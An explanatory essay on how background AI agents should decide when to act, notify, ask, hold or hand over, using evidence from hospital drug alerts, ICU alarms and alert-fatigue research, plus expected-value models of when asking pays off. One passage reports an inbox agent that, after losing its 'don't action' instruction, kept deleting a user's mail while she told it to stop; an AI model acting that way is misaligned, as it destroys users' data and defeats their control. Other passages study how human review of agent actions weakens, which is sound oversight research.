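# When a background AI agent should act, ask or interrupt: designing the policy with evidence from medicine

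## What a background agent has to decide, and why medical alerts are relevant

A background agent is an AI system that keeps working on a person's behalf, with access to that person's tools and accounts, while the person is not watching. For example, it may go through the mail at six in the morning and find that two appointments clash when nobody is awake to consult. It can fix the clash, mention it, ask about it, leave it for later or pass it to somebody else, and it needs a policy for choosing among these options. Hospitals have faced a related problem for decades because their software interrupts doctors and nurses with warnings. Researchers have studied how staff respond to these warnings and what happens to the patients.

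### Background agents at the end of 2026

OpenAI's Dots are a convenient example because so many people can now have one. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). European users gained access in the same rollout, and OpenAI will turn Dots on by default for enterprise teams on 13 January (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Some people will therefore have an agent at work that they didn't choose. Meta's Muse and Grok Bots are rival products.

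Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and users can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). It runs in the cloud, so it keeps running when the user's laptop is shut. Between conversations, it can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). In one OpenAI demonstration, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. Once the user picks one, the dot brings up the order and waits for approval before placing it.

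The limits on a dot vary with the action. When it does background research unprompted, it uses read-only tools. Users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require the dot to get approval first, and some tasks, such as changing a password, are always left to the user. An activity view lets the user watch, stop or redirect the work. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI also makes agents for company workspaces. According to its *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business*, every action that changes something in a connected app is set to "Always ask" by default, and customers can relax some of these settings to "Never ask". "Always ask" is a cautious default, but it produces the most questions.

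Early reviewers had mixed experiences. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of agents, did nothing beyond the initial setup and began to receive observations she found amazing. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, was rescheduling a flight when his dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he had not yet read, which is a very good reason to interrupt someone. But he also had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages" and advised most readers to wait a week or two. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found the permission requests natural. His dot started with almost no access and asked for more as his tasks required it.

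These are three technology writers' impressions, two of them written in launch week. Voorhees saw each permission request when it was new and was needed for something he had just asked for, which is when requests are least likely to annoy. Shipper does not make clear whether he got too many permission requests or the permissions failed to work. Still, the reviews show that one product can produce both a very useful warning and a good deal of friction within a few days.

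### How much to leave to the agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, mainly argues that a more capable model does not have to be more independent. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and treats this as something developers choose. It defines agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and high autonomy. Giving it many tools and making it stop repeatedly for feedback would increase its agency and reduce its autonomy.

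The essay describes five levels, each named after the user's role:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and work, and the user can take over any task.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out long stretches of work, and turns to the user for preferences and direction.
4. **Approver.** The user's part is mainly to allow or refuse what the agent proposes.
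5. **Observer.** The user watches.

Dots span several of these levels. A user is an observer of a dot's read-only research, an approver of its purchases and an operator when a password needs changing. So it seems better for a designer to assign a level to each kind of action than to the product as a whole.

The essay leaves "When should an agent consult the user?" as an open question for developers, and suggests that the model might work out the timing from context through its own reasoning. It usefully adds that the agent should have some idea of what the particular user can contribute. Most people can say which of two flights they prefer, but few know whether two drugs are safe together.

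### Five responses and two errors

Consider an agent that handles one person's mail, calendar, prescription refills and smartwatch readings. The user has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years and spends much of the working day in meetings. When something comes up, the agent can respond in five ways.

| Response | What the agent does | A matter that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Does it without a message | A shop's newsletter arrives, and the agent files it where the user keeps such mail |
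| Notify | Tells the user, with or without having acted | The dentist moves a check-up by half an hour on a free afternoon; the agent corrects the calendar and tells the user |
| Ask | Waits for the user's answer | The pharmacy wants more for the usual refill than it did last time |
| Hold | Keeps the matter for later | The watch records a resting pulse slightly above normal for one night |
| Hand over | Passes it to another person | A specialist prescribes a second drug whose leaflet warns against the user's tablet; the agent sends the question to the pharmacist, as the user agreed in advance |

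An agent can combine these options. For example, if it hands a question over to the pharmacist, it also notifies the user, who would presumably want to know.

Asking can be unsafe because nothing happens until the user replies. If the agent asks about the price of a refill and the user doesn't answer over a long weekend, the user can run out of tablets. Holding is also risky, because if the agent doesn't set a date or a condition for looking again, such as a third night of raised pulse, it has in effect dropped the matter.

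Messages also differ in how much they require of the user. An interruption is a message that requires the user's attention at a moment the user did not choose. A passive notice is information the user can find without stopping work, such as an entry in the Dots activity view. An approval request is a question that stops a specific action until the user allows or refuses it. Escalation means passing a decision or a warning to someone with the authority or knowledge to deal with it. The agent would escalate the price of the refill to the user and the drug combination to the pharmacist.

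An agent can make two opposite mistakes. It can interrupt the user unnecessarily, for instance by asking permission to file the newsletter, or stay silent when the user needs to hear from it, for instance by holding back the pulse reading night after night while the number climbs.

An agent is also silent when it acts without asking. In February 2026 Summer Yue told an agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more, and her instruction to wait was lost. Her account and screenshots on Willison's weblog (2026) show that the agent kept clearing out old mail while she repeatedly told it to stop. Yue was right to require the agent to ask first, but her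 rule existed only in the conversation. A block on deletion enforced by software outside the conversation would have survived the compaction.

The two errors trade off against each other, because an agent that cannot tell important matters from trivial ones can miss fewer of the important ones only by raising more of everything. A user sees every needless question but may not notice a missing warning until the tablets run out. Complaints and ratings will therefore tend to push developers towards making the agent stay silent, even where silence is the worse mistake. Needless interruptions can eventually have the same effect as silence, because someone who has dismissed forty trivial notices may well dismiss the next one even if it matters.

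### The medical systems

Hospitals have a great deal of experience with that last problem, most of it from three kinds of system.

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record for problems such as an allergy, a clash with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. If it finds one, it shows a prescribing alert before the order goes through. Many of these alerts let the doctor continue after a click or a short explanation, but a hard stop blocks the order until it meets some condition.

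Bedside monitors track measurements such as heart rhythm, breathing and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. A patient can set one off by rolling over or loosening a sensor. The smartwatch in the running example is the nearest equivalent, since it also takes continuous readings through an imperfect sensor, but its wearer is probably well.

Tools that predict deterioration use vital signs, laboratory results and other data to estimate the risk that a patient will soon become much sicker, for example from sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When the estimate passes a threshold, the tool alerts a nurse or an emergency team. Alerts that predict uncommon events are often false alarms, even when the tool is fairly good. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are going to deteriorate, and that a tool catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other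 980, or 98 patients. Only 16 of its 114 alerts are right, so its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is about 14%. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that scans a healthy person's pulse for signs of rare disease.

Research on these systems uses three further terms. An override is a clinician's decision to proceed against an alert. It may be wrong, or it may be right, for example because the clinician knows that the patient has taken the flagged drugs together for years without harm.

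Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by exposure to too many of them. A nurse who ignores useless alarms but still responds to real ones does not have alert fatigue in this sense, even if the nurse is very irritated, because those responses are appropriate.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Background agents make it especially easy to err in this second way. Shipper liked being able to sort through his mail and Slack requests without opening his inbox, but anyone who works that way will not see what the filter wrongly leaves out.

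The same user can suffer from both alert fatigue, which involves paying a machine too little attention, and automation bias, which involves trusting it too much. They can dismiss the agent's warnings unread and still assume that anything it hasn't mentioned must be fine. Sending fewer messages may reduce the fatigue, but it also gives the user more chances to assume wrongly that silence means nothing is wrong.

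### Where the comparison is weak

A doctor who receives a prescribing alert is trained, on duty and accountable for the result. The alert is about an order the doctor has just written, presumably for a reason. An agent's user often has no training in the matter and is busy with something else, and the question is about an action the agent proposes to take.

That last difference changes what a click means. Clinicians override most of the drug warnings they see, and users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. The usual click lets the action go ahead in both settings, but a doctor who overrides a warning is trusting their own judgement over the software's, while a user who approves a request is accepting the software's judgement. The doctor also already knows what the order was, whereas the user may first learn of the action from the request,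 and the agent proposing the action may also write the description the user relies on to judge it.

A hospital ward also has staff on duty all night, and the hospital can send an unanswered alarm to a colleague. A private user usually has nobody to answer for them, so the policy has to treat unanswered questions as normal and plan for them. Hospitals can also train their staff, require reasons for overrides and review the records afterwards, while the maker of a consumer product can do little of this. Users can mute an agent that annoys them, an option few doctors have with their hospital's warnings.

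Some of the differences favour the agent. Many prescribing alerts follow fixed rules that apply the same way to every doctor. An agent serves one person and can learn what that person cares about. It can also check things before it interrupts, such as whether the user has already replied to the pharmacy. A hospital's rate of useless alerts therefore doesn't predict an agent's rate well. Findings about attention probably carry over best, because they concern how people respond to the same kind of message after seeing it many times. Findings about whether clinicians were right to dismiss a warning carry over much less well, because they depend on medical knowledge that the agent's user may not have.

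## What overridden medical alerts show about too many warnings

Doctors override most of the warnings that their prescribing software shows them, but this overall rate is weak evidence that they have stopped paying attention, a problem known as alert fatigue. A doctor who read every warning carefully might still override most of them, because many are false or concern a risk the doctor is already managing. Similarly, a user who swipes away nearly every notice from an agent may still be paying attention. Which warnings people dismiss, and why, matters much more than the overall rate.

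### How often clinicians override alerts

Published override rates have been high for twenty years. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies.

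Two newer reviews cover only warnings that two drugs may interact. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found a rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

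Neither average, 80% or 90%, is a good forecast for a particular hospital, and both are even less useful for an agent. In the 2024 analysis, the statistic that measures disagreement between studies (I²) was 100%, which means that practically all the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hospitals use different software, switch on different alerts and treat different patients.

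### How many overrides are right

The most common reasons clinicians give for overriding an alert are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons, but they can also be the quickest options to click. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, describes a study of ten clinical sites whose software offered 177 different override reasons, many of them unrelated to drug interactions.

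Some researchers have therefore reviewed patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues did this for outpatient prescriptions written from 2009 to 2011, using criteria drawn from guidelines and earlier research. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of the alerts overall. The first two columns of figures below come from the tables in Poly and colleagues. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the reviewers judged inappropriate.

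| What the alert was about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Same drug prescribed twice | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Preferred alternative on the approved drug list | 85.0% | 57% | 37% |
| Drug unsuited to the patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
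| Drug or dose unsuited to the patient's kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost exactly the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. Anyone who saw only the override rates would have treated the two as the same problem. Interaction alerts had one of the lower override rates in the table, yet reviewers thought most of those overrides were mistakes.

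However, judgements about whether an override was appropriate vary widely between studies. When Nanji and colleagues studied hospital inpatients, they judged 62% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 12% for outpatients. Two 2016 studies of intensive care units reported 0% and 82%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, so the most likely explanation is that each team applied its own criteria consistently, but the criteria, patients and alerts differed between studies. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a similar spread for interaction alerts, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. The table above is good evidence that appropriateness varies by type of alert, but different reviewers would probably have arrived at different percentages.

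It is also unclear how often a wrong override hurts someone. Van der Sijs found three publications that looked for harm, in which adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of these also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events in 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. Poly and colleagues list an increase in adverse events from inappropriate overrides in all five studies that examined this. But one of the five is the allergy study in which van der Sijs reports no preventable events, so this count deserves some caution.

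A high override rate does not show that alerts are useless. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, of which 58 found that alerts improved prescribing, though most of the studies fell short on quality. Drug interaction alerts were among the least effective, with improvements in only 5 of 10 studies. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent.

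### Why a careful prescriber would override most alerts

How often a careful person should dismiss an alert depends on its positive predictive value, which three quantities determine:

- *p*, the share of orders that are harmful
- *s*, the sensitivity, which is the share of harmful orders that trigger an alert
- *f*, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless orders that trigger one

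True alerts make up *ps* of all orders, and false alerts make up (1 − *p*)*f*. The positive predictive value is the true alerts divided by all the alerts:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 1 order in 200 is harmful, and the software catches 90% of harmful orders but also flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 2,000 orders, 10 are harmful and 9 of those trigger an alert. The other 1,990 are harmless, and 199 of them also trigger an alert. Only 9 of the 208 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 4%. A prescriber who judged every alert perfectly would cancel 9 orders and override 199 alerts, an override rate of about 96%.

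A prescriber who overrode every alert without reading it would have an override rate of 100%, only four percentage points higher than one who paid perfect attention. But the inattentive prescriber would let through all nine of the harmful orders that the software caught.

Better sensitivity would hardly help here. If the software caught all 10 harmful orders, the positive predictive value would rise only to 4.8%. If it instead flagged 1% of harmless orders rather than 10%, it would produce about 29 alerts, of which 9 would be true, and the positive predictive value would be 31%. Nearly all the alerts come from harmless orders, so a designer has most to gain from flagging fewer of them.

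This arithmetic shows that a 96% override rate can be correct, but not that any actual hospital's rate is. Nanji's outpatient figures for drug-interaction and kidney alerts suggest that some are not. The arithmetic also treats every order as either harmful or harmless. Van der Sijs and colleagues distinguish an appropriate alert, which is true of the patient, from a useful one. A doctor can be right to override a true alert. For example, two drugs may interact, but the doctor may have chosen them because the benefit is greater, and may already have booked a blood test to monitor the interaction.

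### What makes people respond less

Clinicians may still have become worse at responding to alerts, even if most of their overrides are right. The most commonly suspected causes are the number of alerts, their repetition and low credibility, and the clinician's workload.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue. One was overload, in which clinicians have too little time or attention to pick out the useful alerts. The other was desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to a particular alert as they get used to it. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. These held about 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

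Repetition was clearly associated with lower acceptance. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same alert for the same patient that year. For every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. When clinicians had overridden an alert the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats for reminders and 99.9% for drug alerts.

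But this need not be fatigue, because a doctor who has good reason to override an alert in March will usually have the same reason in June. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* reports that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower when the patient had already received the drug (odds ratio 0.03). If the agent in the running example raised the same concern at every refill of the user's usual tablet, the user would be right to dismiss it every time, but might then also dismiss a refill notice that contained something new. Ancker and colleagues could not check for this because they had no way to judge which overrides were appropriate.

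The effect of the number of alerts is less clear. In the same data, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in the likelihood of accepting one, so a clinician who accepted 20% would be expected to accept 14%. Yet clinicians who received more *drug* alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers had not expected this and thought it might reflect something they hadn't measured about the patients.

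Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found no significant link between the number of alerts a hospital physician saw and the share they overrode. The physicians overrode 93% of alerts even though they saw an average of only 1.3 a day. But the study lasted only four days, so it can't rule out that they had learned to ignore alerts years earlier.

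*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its intermediate-severity drug interaction alerts and kept the severe ones. The share of drug orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. The hospital had hoped that doctors would pay more attention to other kinds of alert once there were fewer interaction alerts, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly.

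Even the small improvement may not reflect any change in doctors' behaviour. Among orders that triggered just one alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and about 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced roughly this rise by itself. The records from before the change did not separate the two severities, so nobody can tell whether this happened. Similarly, an agent developer who deletes the least useful notices and then sees a better response rate could not tell from that rate alone whether users were responding differently to the remaining notices.

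Two smaller studies that Ancker and colleagues cite provide better evidence that the volume of alerts matters. In one, expert reviewers examined overridden interaction alerts for the blood thinner warfarin, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. In the other, a randomised trial, public-health officials sent clinicians messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced by 41% the odds that a recipient would remember the content. Those messages are more like an agent's notices than prescribing alerts are, and the result suggests that an agent should not deliver an important warning in a batch of trivial ones.

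Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably fell because patients seen later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may already have been desensitised. In an earlier trial, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation seems to happen with at least some messages.

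Workload made no detectable difference, whether the researchers measured it by patients or by visits per year. Those measures are crude, because a yearly total doesn't show how busy a doctor was when a particular alert appeared. General practitioners in the nine studies reviewed by *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (2025) complained that short consultations left them no time to deal with many of the alerts. What matters may be how busy someone is at that moment, which an agent can partly estimate if it has access to the user's calendar.

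The general practitioners also doubted that the alerts were accurate or relevant. Van der Sijs and colleagues suggest that a stream of low-credibility alerts leads physicians to override the important ones too. One hospital clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them. Asking users whether they feel tired of an agent's messages would miss people who, like this clinician, feel no fatigue because they don't rely on the messages.

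Ancker and colleagues also found that nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. The researchers suggest this may be partly because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. If so, people accept more warnings when they are less able to disagree with them, so a low dismissal rate among an agent's users would not necessarily be a good sign.

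### Alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors are a more extreme case. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units with 77 beds over 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two of those beds for twelve hours would hear, on average, about 187 alarms from them, plus those of other patients.

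Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six serious disturbances of heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even the true alarms seldom called for treatment. The monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, 168 of these alarms were true, and only 12 of those were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Those 12 occurred in six patients, five of whom died. Nurses therefore had to find a few emergencies among thousands of alarms with the same label.

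A few patients and settings produced many of the alarms. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists examined. This patient's heartbeat gave a weak electrical signal in most of the monitor's leads, and the software miscounted it even though one lead picked it up well enough. Another patient had a steady heart rate of 130 to 135, just over the default limit of 130, and a persistent irregular rhythm that repeatedly set off a separate alarm. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The smartwatch in the running example could similarly send repeated alerts to a user whose normal pulse is near the default threshold. An average across all users would hide such cases because they are concentrated in a few people.

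Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded, so their study documents the alarm burden but not alarm fatigue. They describe a death in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, most people in the field accept that more alarms produce more fatigue, but there is no good evidence of how strong the relationship is.

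Wearable monitors have brought the same problem to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* counts 48 studies of alerts from these devices. Thirty reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. Some nursing teams disabled or avoided the alarms because of earlier bad experiences.

### False alarms and missed events

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real event, and people adapt to the two failures differently. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, divided trust in a warning system into compliance, which means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance, which means feeling safe to do nothing when it gives none.

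False alarms mainly make users slower or less likely to act on alerts (compliance), while misses mainly make them less willing to assume that all is well when the agent is silent (reliance). If the agent keeps reporting a racing pulse when the watch strap is loose, the user will respond more slowly to the next report or ignore it. If the agent once fails to mention that a prescription has run out, the user may start checking the pharmacy's website every week. Those checks waste the time the agent was supposed to save, but they give the user another way to notice a problem.

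The two effects are not fully separate. Experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley suggest that false alarms can reduce reliance as well as compliance, presumably because people stop trusting the system altogether. Ancker and colleagues also cite this research as evidence that frequent false alarms can worsen performance on the task they interrupt. Designers therefore have some reason to assume that a false alarm does more harm than wasting the few seconds it takes to dismiss.

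Users rely on the agent less after a miss only if they discover it, and they may never do so. Their continued reliance therefore does not show that misses are the less harmful failure.

### How to measure alert fatigue

Researchers have written about alert fatigue for years without agreeing on how to detect it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews that reported on alerts to physicians. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts appeared and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, which is the information needed to distinguish fatigue from careful judgment.

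Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. If a clinician who rightly overrides 96% of alerts begins to override the other 4% as well, the override rate barely changes, but the proposed measure detects the shift. The proposal is still hypothetical, and they call for studies to test it.

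Ray and colleagues also suggest a quicker check, comparing override rates across types of alert. If clinicians were simply worn out, the rates should be similar. In Nanji's outpatient study they differed a good deal, and the interaction alerts, which clinicians were mostly wrong to override, did not have the highest rate. Ray and colleagues think clinicians may instead have underestimated those alerts, in which case explaining the danger more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts. The comparison is a reasonable hint, but it can't establish whether fatigue was the cause. People could tire of one type of alert and not another, especially if one type is usually wrong, and similar rates could just mean that the types are equally inaccurate.

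Most hospitals will struggle to find a baseline, since their staff have been clicking through alerts for years. The developer of a new agent can record how people respond from the first day. But it would be better to take the baseline over several weeks, because new users are curious at first and the agent has not yet learned their preferences.

### What a designer can infer from a high approval or dismissal rate

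If users dismiss 95% of an agent's notices about their pulse, the designer can infer that the notices rarely lead to any action the software can detect. The readings may be false, or true but harmless. Users may have already known, decided to mention the notice to their doctor next month, or stopped reading the notices. The designer has to look at a sample of the dismissed notices to find out which, because the remedies differ. If the notices are mostly wrong, it makes sense to fix or retire them. If they are mostly right but users ignore them, it might help to send fewer or to explain more clearly why the reading matters.

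The same difficulty arises with approval requests, although users usually approve these rather than dismiss them. Suppose an agent asks permission for 2,000 actions and 10 of them are mistakes. A user who catches every mistake approves 99.5% of the requests, compared with 100% for a user who never reads them. When an agent is reliable, a high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether the user is paying attention. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agent is improving or that the user is becoming less attentive.

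The rate is more informative when the designer calculates it separately for each kind of action, as Nanji's table does for each kind of alert. How often a user approves calendar changes is weak evidence of whether they check purchases. The share of mistaken requests that the user refused is more informative still. This measure is close to what Ray and colleagues propose, and it requires someone to establish afterwards which requests were mistakes.

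If 1 request in 200 contains a mistake, a person who answers 200 requests a year would see about one mistake a year, which is too few to show whether they are still checking. A developer would have to pool results from many users to learn whether people in general are still checking, and even then could not tell which individuals had stopped.

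## Deciding whether to act, ask, wait or hand over

Every question takes some of the user's attention, but it helps only when the answer prevents a mistake. Whether an agent should ask therefore depends on how likely a mistake is, how serious it would be and how likely the user is to notice it. Most of this calculation comes from 1990s research on office software, and medicine has a nearly identical one.

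### The expected-value rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: the software acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. Acting is better when the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold, which depends on the circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying, so the software should be surer before opening one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the software can act when it is less sure. Asking usually does less harm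 than an unwanted action but is less useful than doing a wanted one, so it is best for a middle range of probabilities.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes the medical version of this choice, using a threshold model that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor leaves the patient untreated if the disease is improbable, treats if it is probable enough, and orders a test if the probability falls in between. The less accurate the test, the narrower the range of probabilities in which it is worth ordering. For an agent, asking the user is like ordering a test, and users' answers are often inaccurate.

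Horvitz gave asking one value for when the user wants the action and another for when the user doesn't, but did not separate out how often the user's answer would be wrong. Doing so takes five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the user wants the action
- *g*, the gain if the user wants it
- *L*, the loss if the user does not
- *c*, the cost of asking
- *q*, the chance that the user catches an unwanted action when asked

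If doing nothing is worth zero, and the user never refuses a wanted action by mistake, the other two choices are worth:

$$\text{act} = pg - (1-p)L$$

$$\text{ask} = pg - (1-p)(1-q)L - c$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that asking beats acting only when

$$(1-p)\,q\,L > c$$

The left-hand side is the loss that the question can be expected to prevent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent is 99% sure the user wants an action, a mistake would cost $200, and answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of the user's attention. If the user catches every mistake, each question saves an average of 0.01 × $200 = $2.00, four times what it costs. But the testers in a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, each question would save about 27 cents, less than the 50 cents it costs. The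 user would have to catch more than 25% of mistakes for asking to save more than it costs.

When asking isn't worthwhile, the agent may do better to neither ask nor act. For an inattentive user, if the action is worth $10 when wanted, acting has an expected value of $7.90 and is the best choice. If the action is worth only $2, acting has an expected value of −$0.02 and asking −$0.25, so the agent should do neither.

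It may have better options than doing nothing:

- **A smaller action.** When LookOut couldn't work out which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week. An agent can similarly draft an email without sending it.
- **Another check.** Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands in the same study. In the example above, a check that good would save $1.78 per action.
- **Holding the matter** until the agent knows more.
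- **Handing it over** to someone more likely to notice a mistake.

The rule also limits how much any question can be worth. Decision theorists call this limit the value of perfect information. With a perfect answer, the agent would act exactly when the user wanted it to, which is worth *pg*. Without one, it would choose between acting and doing nothing, whichever had the higher expected value. The difference is the smaller of *pg* and (1 − *p*)*L*. In the example, it is about $2, so no question about this action could justify taking more than about $2 of anyone's time. A question is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied.

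Leaving out *q* can badly mislead a designer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual formula that weighs the cost of reviewing an action against the harm from leaving it unreviewed. When the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, the formula implies that people should review 92% of actions, because unreviewed errors lead to further errors. But the formula leaves out *q* by assuming that a reviewed action does no harm. If reviewers miss most mistakes, most of the harm remains and users have the extra work of reviewing.

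### How one question affects the next

So far *q* has been a fixed number, but each request may make the user less careful with later ones. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a decline in the reviewer's reliability affects safety, using 125 possible actions by a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the agent sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% that seemed riskiest and carried out the rest without asking, 42% got through. The simulation shows that asking more can make an agent less safe, but Turan assumed the shape of the decline and did not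 measure it in people, so designers can't use the result to work out how many requests are too many.

The cost of a question should therefore include its effect on later ones. Suppose each question makes the user 0.2 percentage points less likely to catch a mistake in each of the next 100 requests, and each of those requests has $2 of expected loss at stake. That adds 100 × 0.002 × $2, or 40 cents, which raises the cost of the question from 50 cents to 90. A question expected to save between 50 and 90 cents is then no longer worth asking.

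Users can also stop answering questions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and attributed 80 to automatic approval. Some of these involved users who had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. For those users, *q* is zero even on the few requests that matter most.

### Searching first and asking in time

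An agent can often find missing information itself, for example in the user's old mail. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent missing a piece of information that can search for it, ask for it, or work on the parts of the task that don't need it. The worse it is to notify the user, the more failed searches the agent should accept before asking. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should ask immediately if a notification is at most 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, after one failed search if it is 3 times as bad, and after three if it is 8 times as bad.

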